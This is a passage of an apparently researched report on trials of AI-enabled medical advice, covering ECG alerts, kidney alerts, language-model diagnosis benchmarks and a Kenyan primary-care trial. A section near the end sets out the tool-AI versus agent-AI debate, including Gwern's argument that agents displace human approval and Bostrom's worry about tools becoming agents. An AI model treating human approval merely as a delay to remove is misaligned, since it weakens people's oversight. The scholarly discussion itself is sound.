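For every 100 patients with a positive reading, the prompts added about 11 ultrasounds and five diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less. Roughly two extra ultrasounds per extra diagnosis is a good yield. Still, half of the patients with positive readings had no ultrasound, and the trial did not establish whether their clinicians had good reasons.

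The software also recommended no further testing after a negative reading, but this did not change how often clinicians ordered an ultrasound. About 85% of the ultrasounds in the AI group were for patients with negative readings. Many of those tests may have been justified, since doctors also use heart ultrasound to look for problems such as faulty valves.

Clinicians differed greatly in how often they followed the prompt. Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, divided 165 clinicians from the AI group into 41 high adopters and 124 low adopters. High adopters diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their patients with positive readings, compared with 16.9% for low adopters. High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and tended to have less complex patients. Age and years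 of experience were not significant factors, according to Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*.

This doubling is less impressive than it sounds. Diagnosing a low ejection fraction normally requires an ultrasound, so clinicians who order more ultrasounds will tend to find more cases. Each clinician also had only about four positive patients, so luck could easily have put a clinician in either group. A doctor whose patient had several serious illnesses may have had more urgent things to deal with.

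EAGLE measured diagnoses but did not follow patients long enough to show whether they lived longer. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a model to estimate the longer-term effects, with a stricter definition of low ejection fraction (40% or less) than EAGLE's. They estimated an average gain of 0.014 quality-adjusted life years per patient, or about five days of full health. The cost was $27,858 per quality-adjusted life year gained, below their $100,000 threshold for good value.

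That estimate looks too optimistic. The gain comes from about three extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so each diagnosis would have to add nearly five healthy years. Yet in the same model, a patient with a low ejection fraction has fewer than seven healthy years left, and treatment only lowers the yearly chance of heart failure from 9.8% to 6.5%.

### The Taiwanese trials

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar alert among 13,631 inpatients at a Taipei hospital, all treated by doctors who were not heart specialists. Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the other group. The two groups had almost the same number of ultrasounds and the same risk of death.

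The alerts seem to have improved the choice of patients for ultrasound. Among patients the software rated high-risk, 34.2% of ultrasounds in the alert group found a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Doctors who received alerts also consulted a cardiologist more often (29.3% against 23.5%). However, the extra diagnoses were of less severe cases. Doctors found 15 high-risk patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less in the alert group and 17 in the control group, so ordinary care was probably already finding most of the severe ones.

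Tsai and colleagues also changed their main outcome. They had registered a trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less within 90 days, and they updated the registration 17 months after the last patient's ECG. They disclosed the change and explained why they made it, but it weakens the evidence.

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an alert on 15,965 hospital patients under 39 physicians. The software used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying and warned the physician when it was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer per 140 patients. Topol had just reviewed 88 published randomised trials of medical AI in *When medical AI is lifesaving* and found none with deaths as the main outcome.

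It is unclear how the alert saved lives. It did not recommend one particular test, and high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Their rate of cardiac death fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. If about a tenth of the patients were high-risk, that is about 17 fewer cardiac deaths, out of about 56 fewer deaths in total. Most of the benefit would then have come from fewer deaths from other causes, such as infections, or from fewer deaths among patients the software had not flagged.

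The result also needs to be replicated. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The same physicians treated both groups, and if intensive care beds were scarce, patients with alerts may have taken beds from patients without alerts, which would exaggerate the difference. Thirteen of the investigators could profit from the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

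Two other trials in the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* had encouraging results on measures other than survival. In one, with 1,232 patients, a digital stethoscope and ECG with AI found weak hearts around childbirth in 4.1% of patients, compared with 2.0% under usual care. In the other, with 43,234 patients, AI was used to recognise heart attacks on the ECG, and emergency patients had their blocked artery reopened a median of 82 minutes after arrival instead of 96. Delaying this treatment is known to be dangerous, so a benefit to patients is easier to believe.

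### Kidney alerts and the unexpected deaths

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to a fifth of hospital patients. Doctors detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Software can alert doctors as soon as the laboratory reports the rise. The alert may add little, though, because the blood result is already in the record and, according to *Safety Lapses Prior to Initiation of Hemodialysis for Acute Kidney Injury*, no drug treats the condition effectively. Doctors can mainly avoid further damage, for instance by stopping drugs that harm the kidneys.

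An early American trial sent alerts about acute kidney injury to the doctors and pharmacists of 1,201 patients, with 1,192 others as controls. The alerts did not change how doctors managed the condition, and patients did no better, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, larger trial at six hospitals in the Yale system. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the pop-up offered doctors a set of orders for kidney imaging and for blood and urine tests. Doctors who saw it ordered more urine tests, measured creatinine more often and gave more intravenous fluids. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the 3,059 patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of the 2,971 others.

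The overall result did not show a worrying difference between hospitals. At the two that did not train doctors, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others, according to Physician's Weekly. These hospitals had 765 patients in the trial, so the alert group had roughly 27 more deaths if the groups were about equal in size. A gap this wide would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, but the evidence is weaker than that because the investigators compared several hospitals and outcomes, which made it more likely that some gaps would be wide by luck.

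Wilson asked whether doctors had given too much fluid or become distracted, but told Medical Xpress, "We don't have one clear culprit to explain the bad outcomes" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). Too much fluid is a plausible cause, since damaged kidneys have trouble removing it. A hospital that installed the alert without a control group would probably never have noticed the deaths.

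More specific advice produced a slightly better result. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, randomly divided 5,060 patients into two groups and alerted the doctors of one group to drugs that might be harming the kidneys. Doctors stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% of the others. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 25.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference is also suspiciously large, because if the alerts worked only by getting drugs stopped, about four in every ten additional stoppages would have had to prevent a bad outcome.

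The same group next tested advice written for each patient, in a 2024 *JAMA* trial. A physician and a pharmacist reviewed the records of 4,003 patients with kidney injury and wrote recommendations about tests, fluids and drugs, but sent them to the doctors of only half the patients. Those doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommendations within 24 hours, compared with 24.3% among doctors who were not sent them. The outcome was slightly worse with the advice (19.8% against 18.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors did not use about two-thirds of the advice they received, which limits what we can learn from the trial about its quality.

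*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Patients in the alert groups were less likely to get worse, but more likely to have dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports better results for patients in seven of ten non-randomised studies, while three earlier randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. In before-and-after studies, the effects of other improvements in care can be mistaken for effects of the alert. Alerts can also bring milder cases to notice, which makes the average patient appear to do better.

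### What the additional tests cost

Even a well-chosen test produces false positives. In EAGLE, about six in ten ultrasounds after a positive reading in the AI group did not lead to a diagnosis, and nearly eight in ten did not under the stricter definition of 40% or less. This does fairly little harm because a heart ultrasound is painless and uses no radiation, although it can cause worry and take an appointment someone else needs. The same rate of false alarms would be much harder to justify if the next step were a biopsy.

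A false negative can harm a patient by reassuring the doctor. When Tsai and colleagues validated their model, it missed more than a quarter of patients with a low ejection fraction. In EAGLE, negative readings did not reduce the number of ultrasounds, but clinicians who trusted the software more might order fewer.

Incidental findings are discoveries unrelated to the reason for the test. A heart ultrasound might show a slightly leaky valve that would never have troubled the patient, and the doctor may then order repeat scans for years. Thao and colleagues left incidental findings out of their model, partly because the trial had too few to analyse. Their estimate therefore omits both the benefit of finding something important by luck and the cost of following up something trivial.

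Much of the cost of using AI to read ECGs can come from patients who turn out to be healthy. At the prices Thao and colleagues assumed, two or three extra ultrasounds at $1,801 each come to about $4,100 per additional diagnosis in the EAGLE trial. The trial needed about 200 ECGs for each additional diagnosis, so the software adds $10,000 at an assumed $50 per reading. For the Taiwanese mortality alert, *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* cites an estimate of $59,500 per death averted. The confidence interval runs from a small saving to $385,950, so it is too early to judge whether the alert is good value.

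### Why trials seldom detect better health

Deaths and other serious outcomes are hard to study because recommended tests affect few patients. A standard approximation gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference:

Patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. Because the difference is squared, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. The table applies the formula to the differences observed in the trials.

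| Trial and outcome | With advice | Without | Patients in trial | Patients needed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, new diagnoses | 2.1% | 1.6% | 22,641 | 23,000 |
| Tsai and colleagues, new diagnoses | 1.5% | 1.1% | 13,631 | 25,000 |
| Tsai and colleagues, deaths | 4.3% | 4.5% | 13,631 | 330,000 |
| Lin and colleagues, deaths | 3.6% | 4.3% | 15,965 | 24,000 |
| 2023 kidney drug alerts, death, dialysis or worsening | 23.1% | 25.3% | 5,060 | 12,000 |

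EAGLE had about the right number of patients for comparing diagnoses, although randomising teams instead of patients raises the number needed somewhat. Lin and colleagues reached a significant result with fewer patients than the formula requires. Significant results from trials that are too small tend to overstate the benefit, because only a fairly large observed difference counts as significant in them.

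A trial can also be too small because doctors diagnose the disease less often than its planners expected. Tsai and colleagues calculated that they needed 6,032 patients per group, assuming that doctors would newly diagnose 3% of the control group. The actual figure was 1.1%, and at that rate they would have needed about 16,000 per group to detect the relative increase they had planned for.

Studying survival after an AI reading like EAGLE's would require far more patients. If 5% of patients died during the study without the software, and treatment prevented one death for every ten extra diagnoses, EAGLE's five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients would prevent one death per 2,000 patients. A trial would then need about three million patients in each group. Randomising only patients with positive readings would require far fewer, because they have ten times as many extra diagnoses per person.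 But if a fifth of them died without the software, the trial would still need about 100,000 per group.

Small trials don't explain every null result. The 2021 kidney trial was large enough to rule out a fall of more than about 7%, or 1.5 percentage points, in the share of patients at its six hospitals who died, received dialysis or got worse. For heart ultrasounds, the best evidence anyone can realistically collect may be a trial that counts diagnoses, combined with an earlier trial showing that treatment works. Combining them assumes that the patients the software finds are similar to those in the treatment trial. Patients diagnosed early may have milder disease and less to gain from treatment.

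## What do large language models change?

Large language models can suggest tests from a clinician's ordinary notes, which removes much of the typing and rule-writing that limited earlier systems. The best models diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than general physicians working alone. The gains are much less clear with real patients. In a Kenyan trial of more than 9,000 patients, those whose clinicians had a model's advice did not have significantly fewer treatment failures than those whose clinicians did not.

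### Suggesting tests from ordinary notes

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. If the text is a clinic note followed by an instruction to comment on the patient's care, a likely continuation is a list of possible diagnoses and the tests that would tell them apart. The model can work directly from a sentence in the note that mentions six weeks of coughing, weight loss and night sweats, whereas a rule could recommend a tuberculosis test only if somebody had entered those symptoms as coded facts.

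Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a system of this kind called AI Consult. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its EHR. While the clinician fills in the record, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply comes with a green signal if the model finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The clinician doesn't have to ask for the advice, and can copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

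| Barrier | Example from earlier systems | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the case | 60 to 90 minutes for INTERNIST-1 | The model reads notes that the clinician writes anyway |
| Building the knowledge | More than 35 person-years for QMR | It comes from general training text |
| Gaps in the guidance | Medicare's imaging software could rate only 35% of orders | The model answers almost any question, rightly or wrongly |
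| Unrecorded facts | The Yale rule took no account of how much a patient's diarrhoea had worsened | Still missing unless somebody writes them down |

The third change is a mixed blessing, because an unrated order at least told physicians that the software had nothing to offer.

Developers still write some guidance by hand. Penda's developers gave GPT-4o instructions that set out its role, the thresholds for each colour and some worked examples, and tried to keep its advice in line with Kenya's national treatment guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues warn that such models learn mostly from text from rich countries, so their advice may better suit those countries' diseases and budgets.

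### A benchmark that puts a price on every test

Most early tests of language models in medicine used exam questions, or case summaries that already contained all the results, so they did not measure whether a model can choose what information to seek. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, introduced a benchmark for this. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also supplied the cases used to evaluate INTERNIST-1.

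The model or physician being tested starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of a case. For example, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The model or physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific request and does not interpret results.

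The INTERNIST-1 evaluation could not continue when the program requested a result that the published case did not contain. Nori and colleagues first had the gatekeeper reply "Not Available" to such requests, but that hinted that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. They then had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without disclosing that it had done so. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

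The invented results are probably also more helpful than real ones would be. The gatekeeper can see the final diagnosis when it writes them, so they are likely to fit the true disease, whereas real tests sometimes mislead. A model that orders 20 unnecessary tests in the benchmark is charged for them, but it may not have to deal with the false positives that 20 real tests would often produce.

The benchmark charges $300 for each physician visit, which covers any number of questions until the next test order. Asking five questions, ordering a blood test and then asking two more questions therefore costs $600 plus the price of the test. Another language model translates each test request into standard US billing codes, which are priced from a large US health system's 2023 list. The prices leave out delay, discomfort and risk, so a cheap but painful test looks better than it should.

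A final model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be much the same as for the true diagnosis. The model's judgments differed from those of Microsoft's own physicians on only five of 112 diagnoses, and were stricter in four of those five.

### One model in five roles

With only brief instructions, OpenAI's o3 model solved 78.6% of the cases, but its tests and visits cost an average of $7,850 per case. According to Nori and colleagues, it tended to order tests that were reasonable given the possible diagnoses, without comparing how much each would reduce uncertainty for its cost. They built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to make it do this comparison.

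In MAI-DxO, one language model writes in five roles in turn. In the first, it lists the three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each. In the second, it picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. It argues against the leading diagnosis in the third, looks for cheaper ways to get the same information in the fourth, and checks for errors such as invalid test names in the fifth. The model then asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. In one version, it also sees the estimated cost of the tests and can cancel them.

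This procedure resembles the value-of-information calculation, but the model writes its own estimates in place of measured probabilities. MAI-DxO's developers didn't have to supply any probabilities, whereas Pathfinder's expert had to supply 14,000. The benchmark measures only whether the final diagnosis is right and what it cost to reach, not whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

One case shows where the savings can come from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the roles, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the first round's list of possible causes included poisons available in a hospital. The model asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

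| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, one low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cheapest version of MAI-DxO in the table cost less than a third as much as o3 alone and was about as accurate. The most accurate version cost $4,788 more per case than the cheapest and solved 5.6 more cases in every 100, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer but not a disease with no treatment, yet the benchmark counts both diagnoses equally.

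A developer could also train a model with a reward for correct diagnoses and a penalty for each dollar spent on tests. Someone would then have to decide how many dollars a correct diagnosis is worth, and Gorry faced the same difficulty with his invented costs.

### The physicians in the comparison

Microsoft claimed in 2025 that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians. The 21 physicians in the comparison practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best solved 41% of cases.

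Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, for the good reason that the original cases and their answers are online. But physicians look things up in ordinary practice, and a general practitioner who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist instead of finishing the work-up alone. The comparison measures what a generalist can do from memory, which is a weak baseline for cases that a journal chose because they were hard.

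*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and that this time the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. They solved 36% of the difficult cases and MAI-DxO solved 83%, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. MAI-DxO's advantage therefore shrank from about four times the physicians' rate to a little over twice. Reference books probably explain part of the physicians' improvement, but the two versions may differ in other ways. The comparison still did not include specialists or medical teams.

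The *Science* version also reports results for more ordinary hospital patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes a second set of 325 cases, drawn from the records of patients admitted through a hospital's emergency department. Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of these cases correctly, compared with 47% for physicians. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that MAI-DxO's tests had a lower estimated cost in both sets of cases.

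The recorded diagnoses used to score models on the emergency cases may be unreliable. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, a model that reached the right diagnosis would sometimes be marked wrong, and scores of 80% to 85% may be close to the highest possible. The records also cover only patients ill enough to admit, so they are of little use for estimating how often a model would order needless tests for people who could go home.

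The benefit of the MAI-DxO orchestrator depends on the model it directs. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the difficult cases at about $8,400 each. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case, UA.News reports, but made no significant difference in the emergency cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, rose from 46.4% to almost 69% with the orchestrator. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but gained more on the difficult cases, rising from 72% to almost 87%, Inc. Russia reports. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without the orchestrator. It is unclear why GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 without the orchestrator.

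Other work has started from real hospital records. Smithsonian Magazine reports an April 2026 study in *Science* in which a preview version of OpenAI's o1 outperformed practising physicians using the written records of emergency patients. Working from a record is still easier than working with a patient, because staff have already decided what to ask and what to write down. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients would also receive standard care, and researchers would compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

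### Tests for patients whose doctors ordered none

Every patient in Microsoft's benchmark has something wrong with them. Most clinic visits are different, and the main risk there is that a model recommends unnecessary tests. A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* measured this with 20 general-purpose language models and 200 anonymised notes from outpatient clinics and emergency departments. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports that each model wrote a care plan from each note. Other language models then listed the orders in these plans and in the physicians' own plans, and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates.

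The models recommended diagnostic tests costing an average of $176 per visit, compared with $71 for the physicians. Their whole plans, including drugs and referrals, averaged $314, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans, so tests made up about half of the difference. The average plan cost ranged from $209 to $599 depending on the model.

Physicians had ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, and most of the extra testing was for these patients. Depending on the model, the plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits. Common additions were blood counts, general blood chemistry, cholesterol, thyroid tests and haemoglobin A1c, which measures average blood sugar. These tests are cheap, find something in a few people and are easy to justify for almost anyone, but the threshold approach would often rule them out for patients with a low pre-test probability.

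Some of the additions were good advice, since nearly a fifth of the models' plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. The other plans were not necessarily wasteful, because guidelines do not cover every reasonable decision, but a large share of the extra spending lacked guideline support.

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. A physician who has seen the patient may know things the note leaves out, such as that another clinic did the same blood tests last month or that the patient refused them. Asking for a care plan also invites a thorough answer, and a clinician would not order everything on the list. If clinicians accepted a third of the extra tests, the added cost would be about $35 per visit instead of $105.

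Telling the models to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money, made their plans cheaper, but the plans still cost more than the physicians'. In Microsoft's benchmark, o3 without the MAI-DxO orchestrator also spent about 2.6 times as much as the physicians, although GPT-4o spent slightly less. MAI-DxO's costs were lower because its procedure compared prices and alternatives before each order. Nobody has shown that it would save money in a clinic where two-thirds of patients may need no tests.

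### Doctors with certified software

A model's own accuracy does not show how much it helps a doctor. Kremer and colleagues studied the effect on doctors in the ALLIANCE trial, reported in a 2026 preprint and summarised in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They randomised 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries to work on complex rheumatology cases with either ordinary search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system based on a language model.

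The share of cases in which the physician's first choice was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search. The improvement with Prof. Valmed would have looked impressive without the search group for comparison. The 1999 study of QMR and Iliad had no such group.

Physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case, and those without it took 206. The faster group made no more mistakes, although Yesil Science calls the result an acceleration of "confident mistakes", and saving almost two minutes per case is useful to a busy doctor. The trial's researchers were more worried that some physicians relied on the software too much and were overconfident. The trial scored diagnoses and reasoning on written cases, so it provides no evidence about whether the software led physicians to choose better tests.

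### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial randomised 103 of them to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians then judged the reported events from summaries that did not identify the officer.

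Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes no effect and a slight increase in the odds, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted figure favours AI Consult. The adjustment accounts for which clinic and which officer each patient saw, and the groups were very unevenly spread across clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI Consult patients, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at clinics with many AI Consult patients, perhaps because people there are sicker, the raw comparison makes AI Consult look worse than it is.

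| Treatment failures (invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Patients in both clinics do better with AI (odds ratio about 0.75 to 0.8). The combined figures show the opposite because three-quarters of the AI patients attend the clinic where failure is more common, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This is the most likely explanation for the Kenyan result, although Agweyu and colleagues do not state it explicitly. Differences between officers may also contribute, since a few officers with unusually many failures could shift a total of only 196 failures.

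The adjusted figure is the better estimate for this reason, but it is not strong evidence. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 16 clinics did better with AI Consult, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, so the 14 results are not independent confirmations.

The trial was also too small for a benefit of this size. Its planners wanted to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for any advice system. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to about 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients, using the standard formula and the planners' allowance for patients sharing an officer. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

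The trial also found no signs of harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the software, though a trial of this size could easily miss rare harms. AI Consult cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. Penda received free computing credits from OpenAI, and two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

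Experts who compared 2,000 sets of notes rated those written with AI Consult more highly. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, with similar gains for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, by Korom and colleagues (2025), linked an almost identical tool to better notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. But officers could copy AI Consult's text into the record, so better notes may not mean better care. Measures taken outside the notes, such as treatment failure, aren't affected by this copying.

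### Red alerts and the tests that did not follow

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts, which mark care that the model judges wrong or harmful. The panel considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

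By the strictest definition, the override rate was 23.2%, lower than most rates for earlier alerts. Partial responses seem to be the larger problem. Even if the panel judged all 232 refusals unjustified, the other 484 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed at least some of the advice. Some may have changed the drug as advised but left out the recommended test. The published totals do not separate tests from treatments.

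If the panel's ratings are right, poor advice cannot explain most of these decisions. Some might have been made for reasons the officer did not record, such as the patient having declined a test or being unable to afford it. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, but reviewers already found the advice appropriate nine times out of ten. That leaves little room to improve the advice and far more to improve how clinicians use it.

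The trial's diabetes figures come closest to measuring whether the software led to more tests. Officers classified 1,447 of 2,904 patients (50%) as at risk of type 2 diabetes with AI Consult, and 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) without it. They then tested only 5.1% of the at-risk patients in the AI Consult group and 5.8% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult lowered the at-risk share by recognising patients who already had diabetes. Their counts do not confirm this, since 32 patients in the AI Consult group and 33 in the control group had a diabetes diagnosis, although these counts may leave out patients with long-standing diabetes. The low testing rate is easier to explain. Most patients had come with a fever or an infection, and when half of all patients are classed as at risk, an officer has little reason to test any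 one of them that day.

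## How does advising compare with letting the computer order the test?

More patients get a recommended vaccine or test when the computer starts the order itself than when it advises a clinician to do so. Two trials that compared these methods found gains of 12 to 32 percentage points, which is more than reminders usually achieve over no advice. But automatic ordering is an improvement only if most of the recommendations are right. Hospitals have so far automated simple actions with fairly reliable rules.

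### The argument that AI should choose its own data

Writers on AI disagree about a similar question. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle is easier to confine than a system that acts, and people can sometimes check its answers. Holden Karnofsky proposed a related idea, "tool AI", with Google Maps as his example. A tool works out which action would best serve a goal and shows it to a person to consider, while an agent carries the action out. By this definition, software that recommends a potassium test is a tool, and software that sends the order to the laboratory is an agent.

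In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents, which act on their own, will displace tools, which only advise, partly because people slow the process down. If a person's approval takes half of the time needed for each decision, making the software infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. People also tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a system, so the delay brings less and less benefit.

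The other reason is that an agent can learn more from less data by choosing the data itself. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale of 1,000 steps where "safe" changes to "dangerous". With examples picked at random, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the change to within a step or so. If it picks each example itself, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form, along with clinical trials that adapt as results come in. Sequential diagnosis uses the same principle.

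Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose only to give advice. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. In medicine, the agent might have to learn this partly from patients who had tests they didn't need.

Bostrom also worried that a very capable tool might need such powerful search and planning methods that it would begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In that case, he thought, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers could see what criteria it was using. Trials of hospital software can't settle whether he was right, but they provide evidence about what is lost when a person has to carry out the advice.

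### Could an adviser simply name the tests?

One reply to Gwern is that an adviser can also choose its data, by naming the query and leaving a person to run it. Gorry's program already worked this way in the 1960s. In Gwern's scale example, choosing each example well reduces the number needed from 1,000 to ten, and the reduction would be the same if a person looked up the answers. Many of Gwern's other examples involve choices made entirely inside a computer, such as which images to train on. A developer could allow those choices without letting the system act on anything outside.

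The weakness of this reply is that people do not run every query the program requests. How much that matters depends on whether the program has a good substitute for a refused query. If a person refused half of the requests in the example, and the program could always propose a neighbouring point instead, the search would take about 20 requests, still far fewer than 1,000. A medical test often has no such substitute. For example, the next best test for a suspected infection may reveal little about it.

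Refusals also compound when each test depends on the one before. If doctors follow half of the recommendations and nothing can replace a refused test, about 3% of patients will complete a plan of five successive tests (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The benefit lost by only advising therefore depends on how often doctors follow the advice and how much better the results are when the computer orders the tests itself.

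### Standing orders against reminders

A standing order is a rule agreed in advance that lets staff or software start an action without a new decision by a doctor. *Inpatient computer-based standing orders vs physician reminders* (Dexter, Perkins, McDonald and colleagues, 2004) compared standing orders with reminders for vaccines in a trial of 3,777 patients discharged from six wards of a public teaching hospital. In both groups, the computer worked out who was eligible. For one group, it reminded the physician during routine order entry and included a vaccine order. For the other, it sent a vaccine order straight to the nurses at discharge.

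Under standing orders, 42% of eligible patients received a flu vaccine, compared with 30% under reminders. For the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, the figures were 51% and 31%. The trial is good evidence that removing the physician's decision increases vaccination, but the two methods also differed in who received the message and when. Nurses at discharge may have had more time for vaccines than physicians writing orders for a sick patient.

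Doctors have been slow to adopt standing orders outside hospitals. Albert, Nowalk and colleagues (2012) surveyed American primary care physicians in 2009 and, in *Standing orders for influenza and pneumococcal polysaccharide vaccination*, described these programmes as effective but underused.

### Default orders against alerts

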